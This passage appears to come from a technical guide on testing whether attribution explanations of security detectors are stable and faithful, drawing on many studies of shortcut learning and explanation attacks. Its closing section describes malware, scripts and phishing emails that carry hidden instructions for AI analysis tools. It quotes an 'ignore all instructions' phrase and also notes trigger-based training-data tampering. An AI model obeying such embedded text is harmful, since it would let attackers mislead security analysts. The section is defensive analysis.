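Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compared the instability caused by sampling noise with that caused by retraining. They trained one neural network on a medical dataset with 30 features, then ran Kernel SHAP 20 times with different background samples of 50 records. They counted a pair of features as unstable if its order of importance reversed in more than 10% of runs. Of the 435 pairs, 47 were unstable, and this fell to 18 with samples of 200 records. When they trained 20 networks instead, 380 pairs were unstable. These rankings averaged importance over many records, so the noise in an explanation of a single alert could be larger. Even so, a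 team that only reruns the method on one model will miss most of this kind of instability.

### Trivial changes to the input

The next test needs a list of edits that the team's analysts agree are meaningless, such as 1% more data or a start time two minutes later. The edited traffic must still be possible, so a change to bytes may need a matching change to packets. For each alert, the team makes the edit, checks that the score has barely moved, and runs the explanation method again with the same seed so that sampling noise doesn't affect the result.

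If 1% more data raises the score from 0.91 to 0.92, the contributions from SHAP or Integrated Gradients must change by at least 0.01 in total. If they change by 0.20, credit has shifted between features even though the output barely changed. The explanation may still describe the model correctly. A decision tree, for example, might branch at exactly that volume, so slightly more data sends the alert down a different path. The team should check the model before concluding that the explanation method is at fault.

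A team can set a threshold by asking analysts what they would look up first for each feature. An edit fails if it changes that first lookup or reverses the sign of a displayed contribution. If none of 300 alerts fails, the team can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, as long as the alerts are a fair sample. The sample should include events that the model judged harmless. Reading the worst cases individually also helps, because a good average can hide a few alerts whose explanations change completely.

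*Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes a harsher experiment on traffic from internet-connected devices. The researchers used DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for the smallest change to an input that alters the model's classification. They generated explanations for 100 samples from each of three datasets before and after the change, then calculated what fraction of the ten most important features appeared in both explanations.

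| Dataset | SHAP overlap | LIME overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT | 0.799 | 0.851 |
| N-BaIoT | 0.319 | 0.431 |
| BoT-IoT | 0.450 | 0.851 |

LIME's lists changed less on all three datasets, but this doesn't clearly count in its favour, since a method that gave every alert the same list would have an overlap of 1. DeepFool is designed to change the verdict, and when the verdict changes, a good explanation should usually change too. On BoT-IoT, LIME kept most of its top ten features even for samples whose verdict had flipped. Its top features on that dataset also rarely included any that DeepFool had altered, while SHAP's included them more often as the alterations grew. This suggests that LIME's lists were stable partly because they didn't reflect how the model reached its verdicts.

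The researchers also trained models with an invented feature unrelated to attacks. After the DeepFool changes, LIME ranked this feature first on BoT-IoT and made it prominent on the other two datasets, while SHAP was less affected. The researchers treat this as a failure of LIME, which is right only if the trained models ignored the feature. A neural network can learn to use noise, and an explanation should show when it has.

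The Edge-IIoT result is the closest to a test of trivial changes because few verdicts flipped there. Both methods kept about eight of their ten features. The other figures combine unwanted instability with changes that were appropriate because the verdict had flipped. A team running its own test can avoid combining the two by excluding every edit that flips the verdict.

### Retraining and correlated features

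For the retraining test, engineers keep the data and settings fixed, train the model with perhaps 20 different seeds, and explain the same alerts with every version. They then calculate the flip rate for each pair of features, which is the share of versions that rank the pair in the less common order. The highest possible rate is 50%, the same as for a coin toss. Using the same alerts throughout is important. On their medical data, Caraker and colleagues found 162 unstable pairs when the test records changed along with the seed, and 102 when the records stayed fixed.

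Correlated features are the main cause of unstable explanations. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) reported that strong correlations, the model's settings and the optimisation routine all produced inconsistent explanations. The experiments used ridge regression, decision trees and a neural network on two real intrusion datasets. In *Stabilising Explainability Fragility in Cybersecurity AI*, Vourganas and Michala (2026) proved that correlation among features increases the variance of attributions. They tested this with linear, tree-based, kernel and neural models on UNSW-NB15, a standard intrusion dataset, and used Kendall's τ to compare explanations across random resamples.

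Vourganas and Michala also compared the full set of features with pruned sets. One of their pruning criteria was the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² measures how well the other features predict a given feature. If bytes and packets have a correlation of 0.9, and no other feature helps predict either, R² is 0.81 and the factor is 5.3. Detection performance held steady across their experiments. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single dataset, and detection on a different network might depend on the pruned features.

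### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker and colleagues proved that some of this instability is unavoidable. Their theorem, the Attribution Impossibility, concerns global rankings, which order features by their average importance over many events. It uses three definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that model gives the first feature more importance.
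- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every retrained version of the model.
- A ranking is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness that Warnecke and colleagues measured.)

The theorem states that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can reverse the order of two correlated features. Suppose bytes are more important than packets in version A, and less important in version B. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both versions. Putting bytes first would then be unfaithful to version B, and putting packets first would be unfaithful to version A.

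Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof is short, so its conclusion depends almost entirely on the premise that retraining can reverse the order. They show that this premise holds when two features carry the same information and the training procedure treats them alike, in which case each order occurs half the time.

A high correlation between two features is not enough to make their order of importance unstable. In a set of real loan records, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order stayed stable because age was about three times as important. In the medical data, two measures of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order had a flip rate of 48%. A team can therefore use correlations to choose which pairs to test, but it has to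 retrain the model to find out which of them flip.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a single fixed model. If nobody retrains the model, its feature ranking doesn't change, and a method like TreeSHAP can be faithful, complete and perfectly repeatable. Problems arise when someone compares tickets from two versions of the model, or writes a playbook that assumes the next version will use the same features.

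#### How uneven the credit can become

Gradient-boosted trees, a popular type of model for tabular security data, are particularly prone to favouring one of two correlated features. They build trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to use bytes, it also uses up most of the information in packets. With a correlation of ρ, the share of the variance in packets that bytes doesn't account for is 1 − ρ². In Caraker and colleagues' simplified model, the numbers of times the trees use the two features are in the same proportion, which gives

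importance of the favoured feature / importance of the other = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.9 the ratio is 1/0.19, or about 5.3. The two features are equally informative, but the explanation makes one look five times as important as the other, and a different random seed could reverse their order.

Real trees don't extract all the information in a feature at once, so the actual imbalance is smaller than the formula predicts. When Caraker and colleagues counted how often trained trees used each feature at ρ = 0.9, the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 2.5 depending on tree depth, and was lowest at a depth of three. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. A random forest with enough trees, which it trains independently, should share the credit almost equally, though Caraker and colleagues derived this result without testing it. A team that cares about stable explanations might therefore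 try a forest or shallow boosted trees before anything more elaborate.

#### How common the problem is

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 boosted-tree models on each. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one correlated pair of features had a flip rate above 10%. That share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for larger ones. The survey counted flips in any correlated pair, including pairs far down the importance ranking, so the most important feature probably changes in fewer than 68% of datasets. The paper's introduction, however, describes the 68% as datasets where the most important feature changes.

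These were general benchmark datasets, so the figure may not apply directly to a SOC. It could be worse there, because network datasets often have dozens of features that measure nearly the same thing, and attacks are rare in them. In a simulation with 20 pairs of correlated features, seven pairs were unstable when the two classes were the same size, and all 20 were unstable when one class was five times as large as the other. The smaller class gives the training procedure less information for choosing between similar features.

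#### What this means for a single alert

Analysts usually read explanations of single alerts, not global rankings. Caraker and colleagues argue that single explanations are on average at least as unstable as global rankings, because averaging over many events removes some of the noise. This depends on conditions that may not hold for a particular alert, such as the gap between the two features staying the same. If a connection sends a very large amount of data in an ordinary number of packets, every version of the model may rank bytes above packets, even though the two features are tied overall.

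But the proof also applies to a single alert whenever two versions of the model order its features differently, as they do for the workstation. Caraker and colleagues' experiments suggest this is common. They simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated measures of income and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43% would have received a different main reason depending on the model. They also trained 50 models to sort newsgroup posts by topic, and the most important word was unstable for 60% of the posts. Only two pairs of words were unstable in the global ranking, so a team that tested only that ranking would have found few problems.

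### Grouping features and averaging models

The theorem still allows explanations to stay the same if they stop ranking features that the data cannot separate. For the workstation, the screen could show "volume of traffic (bytes and packets): +0.39". That line and the other three are the same before and after retraining, so the overlap and both rank correlations become 1. The analyst first sees that the workstation is sending an unusual volume of traffic, which is true under either version, and can then read the raw counts to identify the kind of traffic.

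Caraker and colleagues group features whose correlations are above 0.5 or below -0.5, then test which pairs within each group are unstable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Multicollinearity* (Salih, 2024) reviews seven ways of dealing with correlated features. One of these removes the top feature, retrains the model and measures how far the remaining features move in the ranking. If the packets feature moves to the top when the bytes feature is removed, the two are substitutes and belong in one group. Vourganas and Michala's CAA-Filtering also groups the attributions of a trained model, so it can be added without retraining.

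Grouping features hides which one the deployed model uses. After the retraining, the workstation's score depends mostly on the number of packets. An attacker who sent the same files in fewer, larger packets might now get a much lower score, and the line "volume of traffic" would not show this. Adding up contributions can also hide a conflict, since +0.30 and −0.30 add up to zero. Engineers should therefore still be able to see the individual figures, and the group should show a warning when its members have opposite signs.

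The alternative is to train several models and average their attributions, which Caraker and colleagues call DASH. The number of models required depends on how close the two features are:

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ², rounded up

Let Δ be the average gap between the two features' attributions across retrained models, and σ the standard deviation of that gap. Averaging over M models reduces the standard deviation to σ/√M. For the averaged attributions to rank the two features correctly 95% of the time, Δ must be at least 1.645 times σ/√M, so M must be at least 2.71σ²/Δ², where 2.71 is 1.645 squared. A team can estimate Δ and σ from five pilot models.

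If the gap between bytes and packets averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the formula gives 44 models. If the gap averages 0.01 with the same standard deviation, it gives more than 1,000. Reporting a tie is more sensible than training 1,000 models to rank two features that are almost equally important. Caraker and colleagues generally recommend at least 25 models, but the averaged order of the two measures of tumour size still flipped 30% of the time with 25. The flips disappeared at 50, but the study included only 50 models, so every average of 50 used the same models.

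The paper also suggests a quick check with five models, which divides the average gap by σ/√5 and treats the pair as tied if the result is below 1.96. This is too lenient if the aim is a stable explanation from a single model. By the paper's formula for the flip rate, a pair that only just passes would still reverse in about 19% of individual retrainings. It is better to require the gap itself to be about twice σ. Across the paper's six datasets, all 228 pairs that met this standard had flip rates below 5%.

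Averaging can produce an odd ranking if the team doesn't also group related features. Across the two versions of the workstation model, bytes contribute an average of +0.20 and packets +0.19, so both rank below timing (+0.27) and the new destination (+0.22). But bytes and packets both measure traffic volume, and their combined contribution of +0.39 is larger than that of timing or the destination.

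An average also describes what such models usually do, which may differ from what the deployed model did. An engineer debugging a shortcut needs the deployed model's attributions, and Caraker and colleagues recommend showing these with a warning about their instability. A team with enough computing power to run all 25 or more models on each event could instead deploy the average of their scores. With the same background data, the SHAP attributions of an averaged score are exactly the average of the separate attributions, so the explanation would be faithful to the deployed system.

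Other remedies change the model or the method. Removing packets as a feature would stop the swapping, but the model could no longer distinguish a large file transfer from a stream of small messages. Vourganas and Michala's SHARP penalises unstable attributions during training, and they report that a stronger penalty steadily improves stability. Several of the methods Salih reviews adjust SHAP to account for correlations. This makes the artificial inputs more realistic, but it can't give a consistent order to features that are equally influential. When Caraker and colleagues tried a related version of SHAP on two such features with a correlation of 0.9, the order still flipped 48% of the time, compared with 52% for the standard version.

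### When a change is legitimate

In the workstation example, the explanation changed because the model did. The new version relies more on packets, and an explanation that still credited bytes would be wrong. Requiring explanations to survive every retraining would reward methods that ignore the model. (Fan and colleagues' five methods, by contrast, disagreed about one unchanged model.)

A more useful question is whether the change in the model was meaningful. New training data might include a family of malware that sends many small packets, in which case engineers would expect packets to matter more. Or a different random seed may have led the model to rely on the other of two interchangeable features. The explanation looks the same either way. For comparison, the team can retrain the old version several times on the old data, changing only the seed, and record how much each feature's contribution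 varies.

Suppose that over 20 such retrainings the contribution from bytes ranges from +0.06 to +0.33, while the contribution from timing stays between +0.24 and +0.29. A later fall in the bytes contribution to +0.09 could then be chance. A fall in the timing contribution to +0.10 probably would not be, and the engineers should find out what in the new data caused it. They should also check whether the model now misses attacks that it used to catch by their timing. The same comparison works for gradual changes over months of operation, if the team explains the same set of alerts with each version.

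Before each release, the engineers can run this comparison and send the analysts a short note. For the workstation model, it might read: "Bytes and packets may have swapped places since the last version. Treat them as one signal, and check the raw counts before concluding that an attacker has changed tactics." Each ticket should record the model version, the explanation method and its settings, so that an analyst who finds different explanations for the same traffic can see whether the model changed.

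## Testing whether explanations describe the model

An explanation can pass every stability test and still be false. Suppose a tool explains the accounts workstation's alert without using the model, by ranking features according to how far they are from their ordinary values. It puts bytes first and timing second. The list barely changes when the tool is rerun, the traffic is edited slightly or the model is retrained. An analyst would find the list sensible, but it contains no information about why the score is 0.91.

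Real explanation methods can also be stable without being faithful. In *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics for Interpretability, Trustworthiness, and Usability*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) found that small changes to the input altered LIME's and DeepLIFT's explanations by almost the same amount (0.249 and 0.242 on their scale), but DeepLIFT scored 0.667 for faithfulness and LIME 0.217. In Kalakoti and colleagues' test on SOC alerts, SHAP's explanations changed about 15 times less than LIME's but were no more faithful. Even perfect repeatability can result from how a method samples. In six of El-Mahmoud and colleagues' 12 comparisons, standard LIME chose the same top features on every run, but the average overlap fell to 0.575 when the sampling had to respect network protocols.

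Faithfulness is harder to test than stability because no one knows the correct attributions for a complex model, so explanations can't be compared against them. Tests instead check for effects that a correct explanation should predict.

### Deleting the top features

If certain features raised the score, replacing them with ordinary values should lower it. A deletion test measures

drop(k) = f(x) − f(x with its k top-ranked features set to ordinary values)

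Suppose the workstation model relies almost entirely on the new destination and, for simplicity, its features don't interact. Here are two explanations of the same alert, each adding up to 0.86.

| Feature | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent | +0.06 | +0.31 |
| Packets sent | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Regular timing | +0.05 | +0.27 |
| Newly registered destination | +0.70 | +0.22 |
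| Hour of day | +0.01 | −0.02 |

An engineer deletes features in the order each explanation ranks them and records the model's score.

| Features deleted | Score, faithful order | Score, unfaithful order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Deleting bytes and timing, the top two features in the unfaithful explanation, barely affects the score. With the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is 0.20 for the faithful order and 0.46 for the unfaithful one. Deleting features in random order would give 0.48 on average, so the unfaithful ranking is hardly better than chance. A team should always calculate this random figure, because 0.46 is hard to interpret without it.

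An insertion test works in the other direction, starting from ordinary traffic and adding the alert's features one at a time. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.56 for the faithful explanation here and 0.04 for the unfaithful one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two related measures: comprehensiveness, the drop when the top features are removed, and sufficiency, the drop when only they remain. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score. With one top feature, the faithful explanation scores 0.70 for comprehensiveness and 0.16 for sufficiency, while the unfaithful one scores 0.06 and 0.80.

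The version that Kalakoti and colleagues used takes many random groups of features, B, and calculates

faithfulness = correlation between Σ φᵢ (for i in B) and f(x) − f(x with B replaced)

If each group contains a single feature, the faithful explanation scores 1.00 and the unfaithful one 0.25. For an alert that the model judged harmless, the model's score is already low and cannot fall much. The engineer should instead delete the features that supposedly kept it low and check that it rises.

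The main weakness of these tests, which LIME and SHAP share, is that deletion can create traffic that could never exist. For example, replacing only a connection's largest packet size with a typical value can make it smaller than the connection's average packet size. The model's score may then fall simply because the input is strange. El-Mahmoud and colleagues extend their proof about explanation methods to these tests, showing that two models that behave identically on all valid traffic can get different faithfulness scores.

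When the researchers made LIME respect the protocol rules, its faithfulness score changed sign in five of 12 comparisons. However, the faithfulness test replaced top features with their averages, and the researchers have not yet counted how often this broke the same rules, so it is unclear which of the two scores is closer to the truth.

A team can reduce the problem by replacing related features together, using values from a real harmless connection with the same protocol. It should also report what share of the test inputs broke a rule. An input can obey every rule and still look unlike any traffic the network has carried, so obeying the rules is only a minimum standard. The strictest check is whether someone could produce the input from actual packets.

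Deletion can also miss features that substitute for each other. If either a high byte count or a high packet count is enough to raise the score, deleting only one doesn't change the score, so neither appears to matter. Deleting both together avoids this error.

The choice of replacement values matters too, so *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* ran its tests with two kinds. This choice can also favour one method over another. Occlusion, for example, calculates attributions by replacing a feature and recording the change in the score, which is almost what the deletion test does. In Bhusal and colleagues' comparison, occlusion scored a respectable 0.676 for faithfulness but received the lowest overall rating. Using different replacement values in the test and in the method makes the test a little more independent of the method.

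Some researchers avoid strange inputs by retraining the model without the deleted features, but this measures how well a new model performs without those features, not how much the original model relied on them. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) studied two systems that identify programmers from their code. Many of the programmers had pasted the same unused template into every file. Removing the unused code from the test files cut accuracy by 48%. When the researchers also removed it from the training files and retrained, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below its original level. The original models relied heavily on the templates, but retraining alone would have missed most of that reliance because the data contained other evidence that was nearly as good.

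### Randomising the model's weights

An explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. In a randomisation test, engineers replace the network's weights with random numbers and compare the explanations of the same alert:

similarity = correlation between φ(trained model, x) and φ(randomised model, x)

The tool that ranks features by how unusual they are would score 1, the worst possible result, because it does not use the model. For decision trees, which have no weights, engineers can shuffle the labels in the training data and retrain the trees.

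A low similarity suggests that the explanation depends on the model, but it doesn't show that the explanation is right, since a method that produced random numbers would pass too. A high similarity can also mislead. Integrated Gradients, for example, gives zero to any feature at its baseline value, whatever the model. In malware data, where most of the thousands of possible features are absent from any one app, these shared zeros can make two explanations look alike. It is better to calculate the correlation only over features that differ from the baseline.

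Bhusal and colleagues' results for this test are hard to use. They define the measure as the correlation between the old and new attributions, so a high value should be bad, but their results table marks higher values as better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.994 and LIME 0.134. By the definition, Integrated Gradients' attributions barely depended on the model's weights, but by the table it was the best method. Until someone checks the code to find out which reading is correct, these figures shouldn't count for or against either method.

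### Fitting a simple surrogate

A surrogate is a simple model, often a small decision tree, that engineers train to copy the verdicts of a complicated one. They can then read the tree as an explanation of the whole model. The basic measure of its quality is

fidelity = number of events on which surrogate and model agree / number of events

When attacks are rare, this measure overstates how well a surrogate copies the detector. If a detector flags 1% of events, a surrogate that labels every event harmless has a fidelity of 99%. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 when the surrogate copies every verdict. For models that output a number, it uses R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces.

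A tool called Trustee trains a decision tree on the model's verdicts for a random sample of the data (30% is the suggested starting point). It finds the events on which the tree and the model disagree, adds them to the data and trains another tree. After about 50 rounds, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity to the model and cuts it back to the branches that cover the most events. It repeats this process about ten times and returns the tree that agrees most with the others.

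The researchers applied Trustee to a published neural network that distinguished VPN traffic from other traffic with precision and recall of at least 99.9%. The network used the first 784 bytes of each session. Trustee produced a decision tree that checked only three of those bytes and reproduced all the network's verdicts on the test data.

The three bytes had nothing to do with VPNs, but they let the network separate VPN traffic from ordinary traffic by how it had been recorded. All the recordings of ordinary traffic began with an Ethernet header, which about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same byte position held different information in the two groups. Byte 49, for example, was usually the protocol number in VPN traffic and part of a hardware address in ordinary traffic.

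Jacobs and colleagues then altered the three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble ordinary traffic. If the tree had described the network accurately, the network would have misclassified all of these samples, but its average F1 score stayed at 0.955. The network could still use other information in the headers. The score fell to 0.856 when they altered bytes 32 to 63, to 0.734 when they altered the first 64 bytes, and to 0.398 when they altered the first 128.

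A tree with perfect fidelity on recorded traffic made a completely wrong prediction about slightly altered traffic. The tree was still useful because it led the researchers to the headers. But fidelity measures agreement only on the tested data, and a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features, especially when features are correlated. Engineers should therefore treat each rule in the tree as a hypothesis and test it by changing the model's input.

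### Results on logs, malware, images and SOC alerts

Bhusal and colleagues tested explanation methods on three security tasks and asked four experts to interpret the results. In the first task, a neural network detected abnormal sequences in the logs of a 200-machine computing cluster with an F1 score of 0.943. For one abnormal sequence of ten events, three methods ranked the first event, a routine message about receiving data, as the strongest evidence for the network's verdict, while others scored it as evidence against the verdict. An expert with over ten years' experience thought this event should not have ranked highly, and wanted to know how confident each method was.

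In the second task, a network trained on 135 features of PDF files detected malicious files with 99.6% accuracy. Most of the gradient-based methods ranked the features similarly, while LIME, SHAP and Occlusion gave very different rankings.

The third task used explanations to detect images that an attacker had subtly altered to fool a classifier. The researchers measured how widely the attributions spread across each image and set a separate threshold for each dataset. On handwritten digits, the better of two measures of spread had a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 93.6%. Integrated Gradients scored highest for faithfulness across the study, but its attributions differed too little between normal and altered images to detect the attacks. One expert warned that an attacker who knew about the defence could design images to evade it.

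Kalakoti and colleagues studied SOC alerts from a 60-day period. They trained and tested a neural network on a balanced sample of 20,000 alerts, and explained its verdicts on 2,000 cases. The network made about 15 errors in 4,000 test cases, but a real queue would contain a much smaller share of important alerts than this sample.

The table compares faithfulness in the two studies. The last column gives the results of a second test on the SOC alerts. This test adds features in order of importance and checks whether the model's probability keeps rising.

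| Method | Logs, malware and images | SOC alerts | SOC alerts, adding features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.67 | 0.76 | 78% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.78 | 0.18 | 74% |
| LIME | 0.22 | 0.42 | 60% |
| SHAP | 0.17 | 0.40 | 64% |

Integrated Gradients was the most faithful of these methods in one study and the least faithful in the other. On the SOC alerts, its score had a standard deviation of 0.38, about twice its average, so its explanations were probably good for some alerts and misleading for others. It also did well on the second test, which suggests that the low correlation does not fully describe its faithfulness. The two SHAP figures may not be comparable, because Kalakoti and colleagues used DeepExplainer, a version for neural networks, while Bhusal and colleagues describe the black-box version. The first column averages over very different tasks, which could hide a failure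 on one of them.

DeepLIFT was more faithful than LIME and SHAP in both studies, so it is a sensible method to test first on a neural network. As with stability, the team should also read the worst cases one by one.

### When a faithful explanation exposes a shortcut

A faithful explanation is most valuable when it shows that the model is bad. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that in 20% of them the model could use a shortcut. They couldn't tell whether this was true of some other papers, because those papers included no attempt to explain the model.

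In one experiment, researchers combined 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. The address play.google.com became one of the five strongest signs that an app was harmless. When the researchers used malware from Google Play instead, the share of malware that the Drebin detector missed rose from 3.6% to 15.4%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so anyone watching accuracy alone would hardly have noticed the change.

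They also re-examined VulDeePecker, the neural network for finding flaws in source code that Warnecke and colleagues had found to rely on punctuation. A simple linear classifier that used only runs of up to three code fragments found 96.3% of the flaws, compared with 81.8% for the network at the same rate of false alarms. The network therefore probably relied mostly on fragments associated with flaws, and little on how the code worked. The problem persists beyond this dataset. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports that a simple classifier using only word counts still achieves high scores at detecting vulnerabilities.

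Kitsune, an intrusion detector that combines many small neural networks, had a similar problem with recorded traffic from the Mirai botnet. Arp and colleagues replaced its 115 features with one, the number of packets in each ten-second window. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this detected 99.6% of malicious packets, compared with 88.2% for Kitsune. Jacobs and colleagues later used Trustee to confirm that Kitsune itself relied mainly on traffic volume. When they slowed the attack, Kitsune's anomaly scores fell into the normal range.

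Jacobs and colleagues also examined a random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used intrusion dataset. The forest perfectly detected Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into leaking data from its memory, but the test data contained only three examples. Trustee's tree identified the attack by the server's unusually large packets. When the researchers removed this feature, a timing feature separated the attacks almost as well, because the recorded attacker had never closed the connection between messages. They then generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection between messages, and the forest classified none of them correctly. These attacks still produced large packets, so the researchers could not have predicted the failure from the tree's first rule alone.

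Another model trained on the same dataset used individual bits of network packets and had an F1 score of 0.999. It relied on the packets' time-to-live, a counter that starts at a value that depends on the sender's operating system and falls at each router. In the recordings, the attacks came from outside the network and the ordinary traffic from inside, so the counter distinguished the two. On traffic from a real campus network, the average F1 score was 0.282, and the model detected none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows. The labels for this test were alerts from another detector and may contain errors, but such errors are unlikely to explain so large a drop.

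Once engineers find a shortcut, they can sometimes remove its cause. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes models that also relied on time-to-live. LIME and SHAP identified the same feature, but the researchers did not consider this conclusive, so they checked the network and found that almost all the machines generating harmless traffic had the same time-to-live value. After they collected new data to fix this, Trustee revealed another shortcut, in a field that controls how much data a machine will accept. They revised the data collection again, and Trustee's next tree contained no obvious shortcut.

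New datasets have the same faults. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) examined 3.6 million traffic records from a network of connected devices. Excluding one type of attack, 99.5% of the attack records came from a single machine. Removing all addresses and retraining the models barely changed the results, even though a model could have used that machine's address to identify attacks. Adding timestamps raised one tree-based model's score from 92.6% to 99.3%, because each type of attack had been recorded in its own period. Timestamps did not help a linear model, which could not separate several scattered periods.

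A model therefore doesn't necessarily use a shortcut in its data, so each model has to be checked. Retraining without addresses can't settle whether the original model used them either, since the new model may have switched to other clues, such as port numbers. Removing too much information can also weaken detection. When the researchers kept only statistics on traffic behaviour, detection of DNS beaconing, in which malware regularly contacts an outside server much as the accounts workstation does, fell from 27.8% to zero. Some of the discarded context may have been useful evidence, so engineers need to decide what the model is supposed to detect before they call a feature a shortcut.

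### Why an analyst may prefer the false explanation

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what its reader expects. The unfaithful explanation of the workstation alert is more plausible than the faithful one. It describes large amounts of data being sent to a new destination at regular intervals, which looks like theft, and the analyst can confirm every part of it in the logs. The faithful explanation is little more than "the domain is new", and an analyst may reasonably think it leaves out what matters.

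Only the faithful explanation shows that the same theft through an older domain would score about 0.21, below the alert threshold of 0.5.

Kalakoti and colleagues' score for matching the SOC analysts' five chosen features is a measure of plausibility:

overlap = number of the analysts' features among the explanation's top K / K

where K is the length of the analysts' list. Suppose the workstation's analysts name bytes and timing. The unfaithful explanation scores 2/2, and the faithful one, whose top two are destination and bytes, scores 1/2. The deletion test ranked them the other way round.

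In the study, both kinds of score ranked DeepLIFT first, then LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. One would expect this agreement if the network used the features that the analysts considered important. If a model relied on a shortcut instead, the two rankings would probably differ.

An expert in Bhusal and colleagues' study chose between explanations of a PDF malware detector by their plausibility alone. The expert would use only those that ranked the average position of images first. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did so, and both also scored well for faithfulness, so the choice did no obvious harm. But the expert made it by judging what matters in PDF malware, without testing the detector. We can't tell from one expert how often analysts do this.

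The researchers took features such as the number of letter-sized pages as signs that an explanation was poor. Warnecke and colleagues, working with the same kind of detector, had treated reliance on paper size as a fault in the model. A deletion test can help show whether the explanation or the model is at fault. An engineer changes the paper size in a malicious file, keeps the file valid and checks whether the score falls. If it does, the model is using paper size and needs better training data. If it doesn't, the engineer should also change any features that could stand in for paper size before blaming the explanation method.

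Analysts can judge well whether they understand an explanation and can act on it, but their approval shouldn't count as evidence that it accurately describes the model. When an analyst reports an explanation that makes no sense, engineers should test whether it describes the model before anyone replaces the explanation method with one that gives more familiar answers.

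## Protecting explanations from outside influence

The person whose activity triggers a security alert usually wants the analyst to misread it, whereas a doctor and patient both want the explanation for a flagged medical scan to be right. Suppose the accounts workstation is infected and the model scores its traffic at 0.91. The attacker has failed to avoid the alert, but can still escape if the explanation makes the traffic look like a backup and the analyst closes the ticket. Insiders can also have a motive to distort explanations. For example, a supplier may want to hide that its detector relies on a shortcut.

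Stability tests measure how sensitive explanations are to accidental changes, but an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage. A low average failure rate in these tests is therefore weak evidence that explanations will withstand an attack.

### Who can interfere, and where

| Part of the pipeline | Access an attacker needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The event itself | Ability to send traffic or files | Laboratory only; barely worked on security data |
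| Text that a language model reads | Ability to send traffic, files or email | Real attacks and experiments |
| Training data | Ability to contribute samples or labels | Laboratory only, mostly with images |
| Model files | Write access, or control of the supplier | Laboratory only; worked on security data |
| Reference data, from which SHAP takes its baseline | Write access to the explanation settings | Laboratory only; worked best on linear models and neural networks |
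| Explanation code | Write access to the software | Laboratory only, though such access lets someone display anything |

In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) tested six kinds of manipulation on phishing, malware, intrusion and fraudulent-shop data. Two changed only the event being classified, which an outsider could do. One of these barely changed the ranking of features (rank correlation of at least 0.92). The other failed on three datasets and succeeded for 8% of samples on the fourth. The remaining four kinds needed access to the model or the explanation pipeline, and all could hide the importance of a chosen feature.

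The weak results for outsiders call for some caution, because Mia and Pritom had to rebuild one method without its original code, and its inventors had reported success rates of at least 97.5% on Android malware.

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes research showing that tampered training data can make a model produce a misleading explanation whenever an input carries a particular mark.

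Text written to manipulate AI tools is the only one of these threats that has clearly appeared outside the laboratory. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, describes 84 malware samples, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, that contain text aimed at AI analysis tools. The best techniques steered about 35% of test runs in the attacker's favour. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine, with a comment meant to make an AI scanner stop reading. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda has found hidden instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails. An earlier sample, described in Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), failed against some of the models tried. These cases show that attackers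 are trying to manipulate AI tools, but not that any SOC has missed an attack as a result.

An ordinary security operations center should first guard against text that attackers place in the data its models read. Tampering with models or reference data matters mainly where an insider or a supplier could do it, because an intruder with that much access can often do something simpler, such as switching the alert off.

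### Checking models and reference data

Engineers can sign a cryptographic hash of each approved model file and set the system to reject any file that doesn't match. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The same check works for the explanation code, its settings and the reference data. Checking takes little computing time, but engineers have to sign again after every retraining. Neither Mia and Pritom nor Baniecki and Biecek report a test of signing. Signing should stop changes by anyone who lacks the signing key, but it can't detect a fault that was already in the file, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier.

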